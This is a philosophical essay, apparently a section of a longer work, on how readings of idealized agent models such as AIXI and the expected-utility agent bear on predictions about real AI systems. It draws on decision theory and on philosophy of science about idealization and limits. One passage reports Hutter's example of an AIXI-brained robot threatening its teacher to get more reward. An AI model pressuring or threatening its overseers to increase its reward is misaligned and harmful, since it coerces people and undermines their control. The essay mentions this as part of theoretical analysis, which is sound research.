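# How Different Readings of Idealized Agent Models Divide the Debate over Agent Theory

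## What are AIXI and the expected-utility agent?

In artificial intelligence, an agent is any system that takes in information from its surroundings and acts on them. AIXI and the expected-utility agent are two mathematical models of an ideal agent. The expected-utility agent comes from economics and philosophy. It always takes the action whose possible outcomes have the highest average utility, weighted by probability. AIXI comes from computer science, where Marcus Hutter devised it around 2000. It considers every computable hypothesis about its environment, gives more credence to the simpler ones, and acts to maximize its expected reward.

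Theorists have proved many results about both models, and few people dispute the proofs. But researchers who accept the same theorem about an ideal agent can disagree about what follows from it. One may conclude that it matters a great deal for how future AI systems will behave, while another concludes that it has no bearing on any machine anyone will build. Looking at the models and their formulas helps explain how this disagreement arises.

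### The expected-utility agent

Suppose someone is setting out on a long walk and has to decide whether to take an umbrella. An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* puts the chance of rain at 0.6 and scores the possible outcomes: 10 for staying dry with free hands, 5 for staying dry but lugging the umbrella, 0 for getting wet. Taking the umbrella yields 5 whatever the weather. Leaving it yields 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. So an expected-utility agent takes the umbrella. In general, the expected utility of an act *A* is

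$$EU(A)=\sum_{o}P_A(o)\,U(o)$$

where *o* runs over the possible outcomes, *P*<sub>A</sub>(*o*) is the probability of outcome *o* if the agent does *A*, and *U*(*o*) is the utility of that outcome.

The utilities must measure how much better one outcome is than another, not just rank the outcomes. If we replace 10, 5 and 0 with 8, 4 and 2, the ranking stays the same but the advice reverses, because taking the umbrella now scores 4 and leaving it scores 4.4. It isn't obvious where anyone would get numbers that measure these differences.

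In 1944, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave a way to assign numbers to an agent's preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates it with a traveller who likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. We offer her a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam and adjust the odds until she is indifferent between the lottery and a certain trip to Bangkok. If that happens when Cardiff has a 3/4 chance, then on a scale with Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, Bangkok gets 0.75.

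This only works if her preferences hang together. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem requires four conditions:

- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if *B* is at least as good as *A*, and *C* at least as good as *B*, then *C* is at least as good as *A*.
- Continuity: if *B* lies between *A* and *C*, then some lottery between *A* and *C* is exactly as good as *B*.
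- Independence: if *B* is at least as good as *A*, then swapping *A* for *B* as one prize in a lottery never makes the lottery worse, whatever the other prize is.

If an agent's preferences meet all four, there is a utility function such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The converse also holds. The function is unique except for the choice of zero point and unit, as with a temperature scale. Mathematicians call a result that derives a utility function from conditions on preferences a representation theorem. In 1954, Leonard Savage derived both the agent's probabilities and its utilities from a longer list of conditions, so neither has to be known beforehand.

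The conditions rule out some choices that people actually make. In a case that goes back to the economist Maurice Allais, many people prefer a certain $2,400 to a gamble with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of the same people prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. The second pair of options is the first with a 66% chance of $2,400 removed from each, so the two preferences together violate Independence, and no utility function over amounts of money fits both. Whether this makes these people irrational has long been disputed. One family of arguments, the coherence theorems, is supposed to show that agents who break such conditions will accept avoidable losses.

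A representation theorem concerns only the pattern of an agent's preferences, not how the agent works inside, and this is its most important feature for the debate about AI. A machine could contain only a long table listing, for every pair of options, which one to take. If the entries satisfy the four conditions, the theorem applies, and some utility function describes the machine's choices perfectly, even though the machine stores no utilities and never multiplies anything by a probability. An agent can therefore be described as an expected-utility agent without computing expected utilities.

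Philosophers have debated the same gap in the human case. Moving from the theorem to a claim about someone's mind requires a further premise, that a person who can be represented as having certain beliefs and utilities really has them. Jean Hampton and Lyle Zynda, among others, rejected that premise. They pointed out that the same preferences also fit a description on which the person's degrees of belief violate the laws of probability and the person maximizes something other than expected utility. Buchak, in *Decision Theory*, sorts the positions by their view of utility. A "psychological realist" thinks it corresponds to something in the agent, such as strength of desire, while a "formalist" thinks it is only a convenient way to write down the agent's preferences. A formalist about some future AI system could grant that its choices maximize expected utility and still expect to find nothing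 resembling a goal inside it.

### AIXI, step by step

Expected-utility theory leaves open what the agent wants and believes, but AIXI specifies both. Its utility is the total reward it receives, and its initial probabilities come from a formula. In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Hutter (2012) calls the model "complete" for this reason and contrasts it with Bayesian statistics, which leaves the choice of initial probabilities to the user.

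The agent and its environment interact in a loop. In each cycle the agent sends an action, and the environment returns an observation and a numerical reward. In chess, the observation might be the position on the board, and the reward +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at all other times. Almost any task can be described this way. Legg (2008), in *Machine Super Intelligence*, a doctoral thesis that Hutter supervised, mentions landing an aeroplane and writing a prize-winning novel as examples.

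AIXI doesn't know how its environment works, so it has to learn as well as plan. Its hypotheses about the environment are computer programs that take the agent's actions as input and produce observations and rewards. AIXI considers every program that a universal Turing machine (an abstract computer able to run any program) could run. It learns only by eliminating programs whose output would have differed from what it has seen.

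Infinitely many programs always fit AIXI's observations so far, and they make different predictions, so AIXI needs a way to weight them. A program *ℓ* bits long gets the weight 2<sup>−ℓ</sup>, so each extra bit halves the weight. This is the probability of producing the program by flipping a fair coin for each bit. The sum of the weights of all programs that produce a given sequence is the probability of that sequence under the Solomonoff prior, named after Ray Solomonoff, who proposed the idea in the 1960s.

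Writers also define the prior as a weighted sum over probability distributions ν instead of over single programs. Each ν has weight 2<sup>−K(ν)</sup>, where the Kolmogorov complexity *K*(ν) is the length of the shortest program that specifies ν. *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026) notes that the two versions agree up to a constant factor for predicting sequences.

Solomonoff proved that these weights, which can look arbitrary, limit the prior's total prediction error. Suppose a computable random process μ generates an endless string of bits, and the prior predicts each bit from the ones before it. The expected squared errors in the predicted probabilities, summed over the entire string, never exceed (ln 2 / 2) × *K*(μ). For a process that takes 100 bits to specify, the total is less than 35.

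Solomonoff's predictor only watches. Hutter's step was to let it act, by joining the prior to a planner that looks ahead to the end of the agent's life. The result, in the simplified form that Hutter gives, fits on one line:

$$a_k:=\arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[r_k+\cdots+r_m]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,a_1..a_m)=o_1r_1..o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The letters *a*, *o* and *r* stand for actions, observations and rewards, and their subscripts give the cycle. The current cycle is *k* and the last one is *m*. *U* is the universal Turing machine, *q* is a program, and *ℓ*(*q*) is its length in bits.

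The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The last sum adds up the weights of every program *q* that, given the actions *a*<sub>1</sub> to *a*<sub>m</sub>, would print exactly the observations and rewards in question, including past ones. This total measures how plausible one particular future is. The square bracket is the total reward the agent would collect in that future, from now until the end. The sums over *o* and *r* average across everything the environment might send back. Each "max" stands for the agent choosing its best action at that point. The maxima alternate with the sums because the agent will see each response before choosing again. The "arg max" means that the formula returns the best present action, not its value.

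As a toy case, suppose the agent has one cycle left and only two programs fit its experience, one 2 bits long and one 5 bits long. Their weights are 1/4 and 1/32, a ratio of 8 to 1, so the agent gives the short program probability 8/9 and the long one 1/9. The agent can take action L or R.

| | Short program (8/9) | Long program (1/9) | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action L | 1 | 0 | 8/9 |
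| Action R | 0 | 10 | 10/9 |

The agent picks R. It thinks R will probably pay nothing, but the unlikely payoff is large enough to outweigh that. Had the long program promised less than 8, the agent would have picked L. (The formula itself uses the raw weights, which give 0.25 for L and 0.3125 for R. Dividing both by the total weight changes nothing about which is larger.)

A small change to the rewards shows the effect of the nested maxima. Suppose L gives 1 under either program, while R gives 0 under the short one and 6 under the long one. With one cycle left, the agent chooses L, because R gives only 2/3 on average. With two cycles left, it starts with R. Playing L twice gives 2 but no information about which program is right. Playing R first gives 2/3 on average and reveals the right program, so in the next cycle the agent can choose the better action for a sure 1 or a sure 6, which averages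 14/9. The total is 20/9, or about 2.2. The agent explores without being told to because it can use what it learns to get more reward in the remaining cycle.

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report with Hutter and Legg among its authors, explains that AIXI is ideal in the sense that no other agent achieves a higher expected reward over all computable environments, weighted by the Solomonoff prior. Another agent may still do better in a particular environment. Legg repeats Hutter's example of two unmarked doors, one leading to endless reward and the other to none, with no way back. AIXI, like any other agent, has to guess which door to take.

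### What is false of any real machine

AIXI has unlimited computing power. It runs infinitely many programs, some of which never halt, and searches every possible future to the end of its life. No computer could do this, however fast. At best, a computer could produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on AIXI's action, but there would be no general way to tell when this had happened. Computable, cut-down versions of AIXI exist, but they are different agents.

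In AIXI, the boundary between agent and world is fixed and perfect. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, models agent and environment as two machines that exchange symbols but have "mutually inaccessible work tapes", meaning that neither can read or alter the other's memory. A real AI system is an embedded agent, part of the environment it models and acts on. It runs on hardware in the world, where people can copy it, inspect it or switch it off. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) shows that this difference matters when two copies of the same AI play a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. An agent that stands outside its world treats its own choice as unconnected to its copy's and defects, while an agent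 that models itself as part of the world can use its own choice as evidence about its copy's and may cooperate.

AIXI receives its reward as a number with each observation. The number is correct by definition, because the agent's purpose is to maximize it. Hutter chose this set-up on practical grounds, because humans would be part of the environment and would want to dictate what counts as good. But somebody has to build the device that issues the number. In 2012 Hutter imagined a humanoid robot with an AIXI brain, whose reward would combine its battery level, the state of its body and a teacher's verdicts. He listed threatening the teacher to get more reward among the things the robot might do.

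AIXI also assumes that the environment is computable. Unlike the other assumptions, this one is about the world rather than the machine, and it may well be true. Genewein and colleagues call the underlying conjecture widely accepted, though not undisputed.

### Trained networks and agent foundations

The systems that people worry about are neural networks, which are made in an entirely different way. A network is a finite program with many adjustable numbers. Developers of language models first adjust those numbers until the network predicts text well, then adjust them further by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earned reward. Neither stage lists hypotheses or searches through possible futures. Meulemans and colleagues observe that the reinforcement stage typically uses the trained predictor only as a starting point for the agent's behaviour, not to forecast what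 will happen next. The network receives reward during training, but usually receives none in ordinary use afterwards.

Genewein and colleagues describe a view on which training a large network to predict internet-scale data is a resource-bounded approximation of the universal prediction at AIXI's core. They consider it an open question how far reinforcement learning then teaches such a network to plan without a programmed planner. They also grant that a significant gap remains between AIXI theory and practice, and compare the theory to thermodynamics, which isn't enough by itself to design a modern engine.

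Much of the argument about that gap takes place in or around agent foundations. This is research on the mathematics and concepts of agency, done mainly for the sake of AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. Arbital's *AIXI*, an entry on a reference site about alignment, calls the model "the perfect rolling sphere of advanced agent theory", meaning that it is unrealistic but necessary for understanding anything more complicated. The comparison is with elementary physics, where students learn about a perfect sphere before friction. Physicists know which forces to add to get from the perfect sphere to a real ball, but nobody yet has a comparable procedure for getting from AIXI to a trained network.

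## In what ways can a model of an agent be idealized?

An idealization is a deliberate falsehood or distortion in a model. Physicists, for example, use a perfect sphere to learn about a real ball, which is the model's target system. AIXI and the expected-utility agent also contain many idealizations, and their target systems are trained networks and the AI systems that follow them. Some modellers idealize to make a calculation manageable for the time being, while others do it to show that a detail doesn't matter. Their reason affects what they may conclude about the target and what evidence would prove them wrong.

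Philosophers of science have argued for decades about how models can be idealized, mostly using examples from physics and biology. *Three Kinds of Idealization* (Weisberg 2007) sorts the earlier accounts into Galilean, minimalist and multiple-models idealization.

### Falsehoods that modellers plan to remove

Rohwer and Rice (2013), in *Hypothetical Pattern Idealization and Explanatory Models*, describe Galilean idealization as distorting a problem to make it easy enough to solve. Galileo, for example, wanted to know how bodies fall when nothing resists them. He had no vacuum, so he studied the case with the least resistance he could find and assumed that bodies fall in roughly the same way in a vacuum. The justification for such distortions is practical and temporary. Scientists should remove them once they have better mathematics or faster computers, because the ultimate aim is a completely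 accurate picture of the target.

A body falling through a thin medium shows how the removal works when it goes well. Norton (2011), in *Approximation and Idealization*, gives its speed after time *t* as a series,

$$v(t)=gt-\tfrac{1}{2}gkt^2+\tfrac{1}{6}gk^2t^3-\dots$$

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and *k* measures the friction. The first term is the speed in a vacuum. If *g* is 9.8 and *k* is 0.1, then after one second the first term gives 9.8 metres per second, the second takes off 0.49 and the third puts back less than 0.02. The vacuum answer was about 5% too high, and anyone who needs to do better knows what to add next.

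On the approximate-description reading, a model of an agent is roughly true of a real AI system, and researchers can correct the model's errors step by step. Someone who reads the expected-utility agent this way might expect a real system to have fairly stable goals and to choose fairly well among ways of reaching them. They might treat bias and limited foresight as corrections to add to the model, as physicists add friction to a simple model of motion.

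De-idealization is the replacement of a model's false assumptions with more realistic ones, and philosophers disagree about how much of it a modeller must do. Some, including Weisberg, have taken the Galilean ideal to require a return to the full truth about the target. Luo and Chua (2026), in *De-Idealizing De-Idealization*, argue that this is far too strict, because nobody knows the full truth about any physical system. When Niels Bohr modelled the hydrogen atom in 1913, he kept the nucleus at rest and ignored relativity. Arnold Sommerfeld soon added relativity. His version predicted the fine structure of hydrogen's spectrum, in which what looks like one line is several close together, and it matched Bohr's results for slow electrons. That was a reason to trust Bohr's model for slow electrons, even though Sommerfeld's still treated the proton as having no internal structure.

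Luo and Chua therefore ask only that a model be close, in the respects that matter, to something more realistic, often another model in the same family. The ideal gas law, *PV* = *nRT*, assumes that molecules take up no room and exert no forces on each other. The van der Waals equation has one constant for the molecules' volume and another for their attraction, and it becomes the ideal gas law as both constants go to zero. Comparing the two shows that the simpler law is reliable at low pressure and high temperature.

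When no such family is available, modellers may be able to find the same feature in a different type of model. The early models of black holes assumed perfect symmetry, and physicists long suspected that this assumption produced the models' singularities, where the theory breaks down. Roger Penrose and Stephen Hawking later proved that singularities arise under much more general conditions that don't require the symmetry. Measurements can serve the same purpose as a better model. Physicists first took Bohr's model of the atom seriously largely because its predictions closely matched the experimental values.

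Any such justification is limited to a range of conditions and a purpose. In Luo and Chua's example, a stick figure is close enough to a person for studying how the arms and legs swing in walking, but useless for studying facial expressions. Their argument removes one easy objection to AIXI, that nobody can turn it into a fully realistic model of a machine, because nobody can produce a fully realistic model of a gas either. But anyone who offers AIXI as an approximate description still has to produce a more realistic model or a set of measurements that AIXI comes close to, and specify the conditions under which it does.

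### Falsehoods that show what doesn't matter

Boyle's law states that halving a gas's volume doubles its pressure if the temperature stays the same. A common explanation of the law assumes that the molecules never collide with one another. They do collide, but in a gas at low pressure, including the collisions wouldn't change the predictions, so even a modeller with a faster computer would have no reason to add them. Weisberg uses this example to illustrate minimalist idealization, in which the modeller keeps only the factors that make a difference to the phenomenon. The aim is to explain, and leaving out everything irrelevant makes the explanation better, so the modeller can keep the false assumptions permanently.

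The philosopher Michael Strevens has the best-known account of why an idealized model can explain a phenomenon. He divides the model into a true part, which lists the difference-makers (the causes without which the phenomenon would have been different), and a false part, which indicates things that make no difference. On this account, saying that gas molecules never collide is a vivid way of telling the reader that collisions are irrelevant to how pressure varies with volume.

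Doyle, Egan and colleagues point out in *Non-Factive Understanding* that without some interaction between its molecules, the gas would never settle into the equilibrium in which it has a definite pressure and temperature. So a claim that some factor makes no difference has to specify what the factor doesn't affect. Computing limits, for example, might not affect whether an AI system prefers winning a game to losing it, but might strongly affect which move it plays.

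Potochnik, in *Abandoning Veritism*, gives a reason to keep a false assumption even when a more accurate model is available. Biologists and political scientists use the same game-theoretic models to explain cooperation among bacteria and among governments. These models assume that strategies spread in proportion to their success, which ignores the genetics of any actual species. Including the genetics would give a more accurate account of one species, but would lose the pattern it shares with the others. If Potochnik is right, a more realistic model doesn't necessarily explain more than a false one.

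Strevens's account requires a model to get the difference-makers right, but some useful models don't. In *Universality and Modeling Limiting Behaviors*, Rice (2020) discusses one that Murray Eden published in 1961. It starts from a single occupied square on a grid and at each step fills a random empty square next to an occupied one. The "cells" are identical, never move and never die. Eden knew that real growth depends on many of the things he left out. Yet the model's large clusters share statistical features with many growing things, and researchers have used it for epidemics, forest fires and cities as well as living tissue.

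Batterman and Rice (2014), in *Minimal Model Explanations*, account for such cases differently. They argue that a minimal model explains because there is a reason why the model and a whole class of other systems behave alike on a large scale, whatever their details. Physicists call such a class a universality class. Their main example is a model of fluids in which particles hop around a hexagonal grid. Water doesn't move this way, but averaged over many particles, the model reproduces how water flows through a pipe, fastest in the middle and slower towards the walls.

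A mathematical procedure called renormalization explains why. Physicists replace each small block of the system by its average, then do the same to the result, and so on. Details that disappear in this process can't matter on a large scale. Systems that reach the same large-scale description belong to the same class. For fluids, three features survive: particles affect only their neighbours, quantities such as momentum are conserved, and the system has certain symmetries.

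Lange (2015), in *On "Minimal Model Explanations"*, objects that if the grid and the water merely belong to the same class, nothing makes the grid explain the water rather than the other way round. He also suspects that belonging to the class is just another common feature, though Batterman and Rice deny that common features provide the explanation. McKenna, in *Marc Lange on Minimal Model Explanations*, replies that Batterman and Rice want to explain why so many different systems behave alike, not why this water behaves as it does. The proof that the details are irrelevant explains that pattern, and the grid is just another system the proof covers. This answers the first objection, but the answer depends entirely on the proof, because without it, as McKenna accepts, the match between grid and water could be a coincidence.

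These accounts give two versions of the minimal-model reading. The AIXI-style agent discussed earlier tried the risky action first because it could use what it learned in the next cycle. Someone might conclude that AI systems of many designs will also explore before they commit. On Strevens's account, those systems would need something that plays the role of uncertainty and of future reward, and this would have to be what makes them explore. On Batterman and Rice's account, the systems could work in entirely different ways, but we would need an argument that the differences between designs don't affect whether they explore. Physicists use renormalization for this, and a theorist of agents would need some counterpart to it.

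Strevens's version also assumes that a modeller can separate the true part of a model from the false part. Rice (2019), in *Models Don't Decompose That Way*, argues that the assumptions behind this often fail. AIXI looks like a hard case because its predictions and plans both depend on its unlimited computing power, so we couldn't remove that power and leave the rest of the model unchanged.

### Several models at once, and worlds that couldn't exist

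Weisberg's remaining kind is multiple-models idealization, in which scientists build several contradictory models without expecting ever to replace them with a single best one. The US National Weather Service forecasts with three incompatible models, each wrong in a different way, because it has found that this gives the most accurate predictions. The usual justification is that modellers have several goals that no single model can fully meet. A more precise model, for instance, tends to apply to fewer cases. Somebody could use AIXI to study learning and a second model that contradicts it to study embedded agents. That would still leave open how each model relates to a real system.

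Rohwer and Rice think Weisberg's list is missing a fourth kind of idealization, and their example comes from biology. Animals of the same species often hold back when they fight over food or mates. This puzzled biologists, since an animal that fought to win would seem to leave more offspring. Many thought restraint must have evolved for the good of the group. In 1973 John Maynard Smith and George Price asked whether selection acting on individuals could produce this restraint.

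In the Hawk-Dove game, which grew out of their work, a Hawk fights until it is injured or its opponent retreats, and a Dove makes a display but retreats if its opponent attacks. In one example, the prize adds 2 units of reproductive success and an injury subtracts 10. When two Hawks meet, each has an even chance of winning the prize or being injured. When two Doves meet, they share the prize.

| | Against a Hawk | Against a Dove |
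|---|---|---|
| Hawk gets | −4 | 2 |
| Dove gets | 0 | 1 |

A lone Hawk among Doves does better than they do, getting 2 to their 1, and so does a lone Dove among Hawks, getting 0 to their −4. The population is stable when both types do equally well. With these numbers, that happens at one Hawk to four Doves, when each type averages 0.8. So most of the animals hold back, even though nothing in the model favors the good of the group.

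Rohwer and Rice count seven idealizations in the game. For example, the population is infinite, it reproduces asexually, opponents meet at random, and winning the prize translates perfectly into offspring. No real population could be like this. They argue that these falsehoods fit none of Weisberg's kinds of idealization. One model is enough, so several conflicting ones aren't needed. Making the model more realistic would tie it to a particular species, when the aim was to cover many. It isn't minimalist either, since Maynard Smith and Price weren't trying to pick out the causes at work in any actual population. They wanted to know whether individual selection could produce restraint even in theory, and found that it could. Rohwer and Rice call this hypothetical pattern idealization.

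A defender of Strevens might reply that the game captures a real difference-maker, natural selection, if we describe it abstractly enough. Rohwer and Rice answer that the type of selection in the model never occurs, and that populations that show restraint are too varied to share one set of core causes. Who is right depends on how abstract a description we allow, and I doubt that examples alone can settle the question.

 

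Either way, the game supports the modest conclusion that restraint could have evolved in this way. A result about AIXI, used like this, would show that some behaviour is compatible with maximizing reward. It wouldn't show that any real system will behave that way, or how likely that is.

### Limits

Many idealized models set some quantity to an extreme value, such as zero friction or infinitely many molecules. In AIXI, that quantity is computing power, which is infinite. On the limiting-case reading, the model shows what agents approach as such a quantity grows. A system with a great deal of computing power should then behave almost like one with an infinite amount, as a very slippery slope is almost like a frictionless one. Whether a system near the extreme resembles the one at the extreme depends on the mathematics, and the resemblance can fail even for simple shapes.

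Norton begins with a sphere of radius 1 and stretches it into a capsule, a cylinder with a rounded cap at each end. If the cylinder has length *a*, the ratio of surface area to volume is

$$\frac{2\pi a+4\pi}{\pi a+\tfrac{4}{3}\pi}$$

This ratio is about 2.57 when *a* is 1, 2.12 when *a* is 10 and 2.01 when *a* is 100, and it tends to 2 as *a* grows. Norton calls this value a limit property. He distinguishes it from the limit system, the object we get by making the length actually infinite, which here is an endless cylinder. The cylinder's ratio is also 2, so anyone who wants to know about long capsules can safely study the cylinder.

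If we instead stretch the sphere in one direction into a longer and longer ellipsoid, the limit system is the same endless cylinder, with its ratio of 2. But the ellipsoid's area approaches π²*a*, where *a* is now half its length, and its volume is 4π*a*/3, so the ratio of area to volume tends to 3π/4, or about 2.36. The cylinder therefore gives the wrong ratio for every long ellipsoid. It works for long capsules because their caps stay the same size while the rest grows, so the caps matter less and less, whereas an ellipsoid tapers along its whole length however long it gets.

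The two shapes have the same limit system but approach different values, so we need to know both the limit system and the route by which the real systems approach it. An AI system may become "more capable" or gain "more computing power" by many routes, and a theorem about one series of agents needn't hold for another series that approaches the same ideal.

There may also be no limit system. As a sphere grows, its ratio of area to volume, 3/*r* for radius *r*, tends to zero. But an infinitely large sphere would consist of points infinitely far from its centre, and there are no such points. A ratio of zero still describes very large spheres well, though no infinite sphere has it. Norton is concerned that similar things happen in physics. A finite chain of masses joined by springs conserves energy, while an infinite chain can start moving by itself.

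Nguyen and Frigg (2020), in *Unlocking Limits*, set out what has to be true before someone can reason from a model at the limit to a real system. Their conditions, in plain terms, are these:

- As the quantity changes, the property of interest settles towards some value.
- The property also has a value in the model, where the quantity has reached its extreme.
- These two values are equal. Nguyen and Frigg call such a limit regular, and a limit where the values differ singular.
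- The target is far enough along for the remaining difference to be tolerable.

Their example of a singular limit is the length of carpet needed to cover a staircase that rises by 1 and runs forward by 1. The carpet has to cover a total height of 1 and a total depth of 1, so its length is 2. Adding more, smaller steps doesn't change these totals, so the length is 2 even with a million steps. With infinitely many steps, the staircase becomes a straight slope, whose length is √2, or about 1.41. Using the slope to estimate the carpet for a real staircase with very many steps would therefore give a length that is much too short.

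The slope is still a very good model of where the stairs run, because every point on the steps gets closer to it as the steps get smaller. So the same model can have a regular limit for one property and a singular limit for another. The standard model of a magnet, which has infinitely many particles, is an example from physics. Only the infinite model has a perfectly sharp transition between magnetic and non-magnetic states, so the limit is singular for that property. But Nguyen and Frigg describe a way of taking the limit that works for how strongly the iron is magnetized. The question "Do AI systems approach AIXI?" is therefore too vague to answer until someone specifies the property.

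The last condition is easy to overlook because a proof that a limit exists shows that the difference eventually becomes as small as we like, but not necessarily when. For the capsule, we can calculate that the cylinder has to be at least 66 times as long as its radius to bring the ratio within 1% of 2. For AIXI, the corresponding question is whether any machine people could build would have enough computing power.

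A target need not be very close to the limit, as long as we know how far away it is. Nguyen and Frigg model a ski jumper as a block sliding down a frictionless slope. On a slope of 30 degrees, the block covers 9.8 metres in the first two seconds. With a friction coefficient of 0.05, it covers about 0.85 metres less. Friction makes a difference here, so Strevens's account doesn't let us ignore it. But we can still infer from the frictionless model that the skier is within 0.85 metres of her predicted position, and with more friction this margin would be wider.

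Outside toy examples, scientists can rarely prove that the conditions hold, because they don't know every force that acts on a real skier. Nguyen and Frigg think scientists instead assume that the conditions hold, and that the long success of mechanics gives them some reason to. The assumption has failed before. Henri Poincaré showed that when three bodies attract one another, tiny differences in their starting positions can lead to completely different paths, so a nearly correct starting position gives a nearly correct prediction only for a limited time. Theorists of ideal agents have no comparable record of success, so they have a greater need for explicit proofs.

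### Standards of correct choice

So far, every use of a model has aimed to show how systems behave or could behave. A model of an agent can also be a standard for judging behavior. The rules of arithmetic determine the right answer to a sum, and a shopkeeper who adds up a bill wrongly is no evidence against them. On the normative-standard reading, expected-utility theory has the same status. If the walker in the umbrella example leaves the umbrella at home, she has made a mistake by the theory's standard, but she hasn't refuted the theory.

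A model of an agent can be idealized in the sense that it sets a standard for judging people. If people fall far short of the standard, that is a reason to criticize them rather than correct the model. This isn't a kind of scientific idealization, because the model has no target system to misrepresent.

Social scientists have had trouble with the same distinction. Rational choice theory, which economists and political scientists use to explain behaviour, assumes that people choose the best means to their ends, given their beliefs. Realists think this describes, at least roughly, what goes on in people's minds. Instrumentalists treat it as a convenient fiction. They hold that people behave *as if* they were rational, and that the assumption is justified by the accurate predictions it produces. Tiefensee (2015), in *Why the Realist-Instrumentalist Debate about Rational Choice Rests on a Mistake*,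 argues that both sides have misread a normative claim as a non-normative one. On this view, to call a choice rational is to approve of it. If John wants to get to Berlin and agrees that taking the train would be most rational, we expect him to take it, and we think something has gone wrong if he drives instead. Experiments can neither confirm nor refute a claim of this sort.

Tiefensee adds a stronger claim, taken from the philosopher Donald Davidson, that we can only make sense of someone as having beliefs and desires by assuming that these fit together and lead to sensible actions. If a man drinks a glass of water, we take him to have wanted water and to have believed that the glass contained some. On this view, people can sometimes be irrational, but something that was irrational throughout wouldn't count as an agent. Rationality would then be a condition of being an agent as well as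 a standard for judging one. Someone could accept that expected-utility theory is the right standard without accepting Davidson's view. Even on Davidson's view, we couldn't conclude that a trained network is rational until we had established that it is an agent.

Social scientists use the assumption to predict and explain what people will do, which is an obvious objection to treating it as normative. Tiefensee concedes that it isn't obvious how a normative claim can help with prediction and explanation, and leaves much of the answer to theories of how reasons relate to causes. The same problem arises with AI. "An ideal agent would do this" doesn't imply "this system will do it" without a further premise, such as that training pushes systems towards the standard. That premise is a factual claim, so evidence can count against it, though not against the standard itself.

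Arguments can count against the standard itself. Many people who violate Independence in Allais's example stand by their choices even after they see the violation. A philosopher who thinks those choices are reasonable will conclude that rationality doesn't require Independence, no matter how closely any machine conforms to it.

The same sentence about an ideal agent can therefore mean quite different things. "Advanced AI systems are expected-utility agents" might mean that the model roughly describes them, that they approach it as they become more capable, or that it is a standard for measuring how well they choose.

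| Reading | Claim about the target system | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Approximate description | The system is roughly as the model says, and researchers can correct the errors step by step. | Realistic corrections overturn the model's conclusions instead of adjusting them, or nobody can find any corrections that work. |
| Minimal model (Strevens) | The factors in the model produce the behaviour. Its other claims needn't be true. | The behaviour continues without those factors, or changes when an omitted factor changes. |
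| Minimal model (Batterman and Rice) | The system belongs to a class whose members all behave alike, whatever their details. | A supposedly irrelevant detail turns out to affect the behaviour. |
| Hypothetical pattern (Rohwer and Rice) | None about any particular system, only that the behaviour could arise in a certain way. | The reasoning contains an error, or the imagined situation has too little to do with the real one. |
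| Limiting case | The system gets closer to the model in some named property as some quantity grows. | The limit doesn't exist or is singular, real systems take a different route, or the quantity never gets large enough. |
| Normative standard | None about what the system does, only about what it would be correct for it to do. | An argument shows that the standard is wrong. A system's failure to meet it doesn't count. |

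## What have AIXI's theorists said the model is for?

A theory of rational choice might help people build agents, describe agents or become better agents themselves. In *Meta-theory of rationality*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, Cole Wyeth, a University of Waterloo researcher who works on AIXI with Hutter, asks when a theory is useful for each purpose and how closely the answers should be connected. AIXI's theorists have offered the model as a standard for judging agents, a design to scale down and a guide to how superintelligent machines would behave, sometimes all in one paper. These uses call for different readings of the model, and an argument for one use needn't support the others.

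### A definition of intelligence

In 2003, Hutter asked what would remain of the AI problem if computing power were unlimited. A program could then play perfect chess simply by searching every line of play, but driving a car would still not be trivial because nobody has said exactly what problem the program has to solve. He concluded that the AI problem "has not yet been well defined" and suggested AIXI as a mathematical definition.

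A definition can assume infinite computing power, just as we can define the shortest route through fifty cities without having a fast way to find it. On the normative-standard reading, AIXI defines what would count as a solution, whether or not any machine achieves it.

Hutter also made the bolder claim that there are "strong arguments" for AIXI being "the most intelligent unbiased agent possible", but what he could prove was weaker. Solomonoff's predictor has a limit on its total error in any computable environment. Hutter found that no similar guarantee can hold for an agent that acts, and he wrote that this forced him to lower his expectations. He showed instead that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. This is a weak standard, since a pupil who is the best in her class at history meets it even if she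 comes last in every other subject.

To call one agent the most intelligent, we need a single score for each agent. Legg's thesis developed one, which he and Hutter had based on the idea that intelligence is the ability to perform well in a large range of environments:

$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

Here π is the agent, μ is each computable environment in turn, *K*(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, and *V* is the total reward the agent can expect in μ, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Suppose there were only two environments, with complexities of 1 bit and 3 bits, which give them weights of 1/2 and 1/8. An agent that expects 0.9 in the simpler environment and 0.2 in the more complex one scores 0.475. One that expects 0.6 and 1 respectively scores 0.425, so it counts as less intelligent, even though its unweighted total is higher.

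AIXI gets the highest possible score because it chooses its actions to maximize this same weighted reward. In his 2012 retrospective, Hutter wrote that AIXI "could therefore be called the most intelligent agent". This conclusion follows if one accepts the measure. AIXI's score is also an upper bound for all machines, but it doesn't show how lower-scoring machines behave.

In the 2003 paper, Hutter also treated AIXI as something to build. He called its uncomputability the model's "major drawback", a criticism that would make little sense if AIXI were only a definition. To overcome it, he constructed AIXI*tl*, a version that considers only programs up to length *l* and running time *t*, and argued that it is more intelligent than any other agent within the same limits. But the computation takes on the order of *t* × 2<sup>l</sup> steps, and 2<sup>l</sup> is about 10<sup>30</sup> for programs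 of 100 bits.

### The 2012 retrospective

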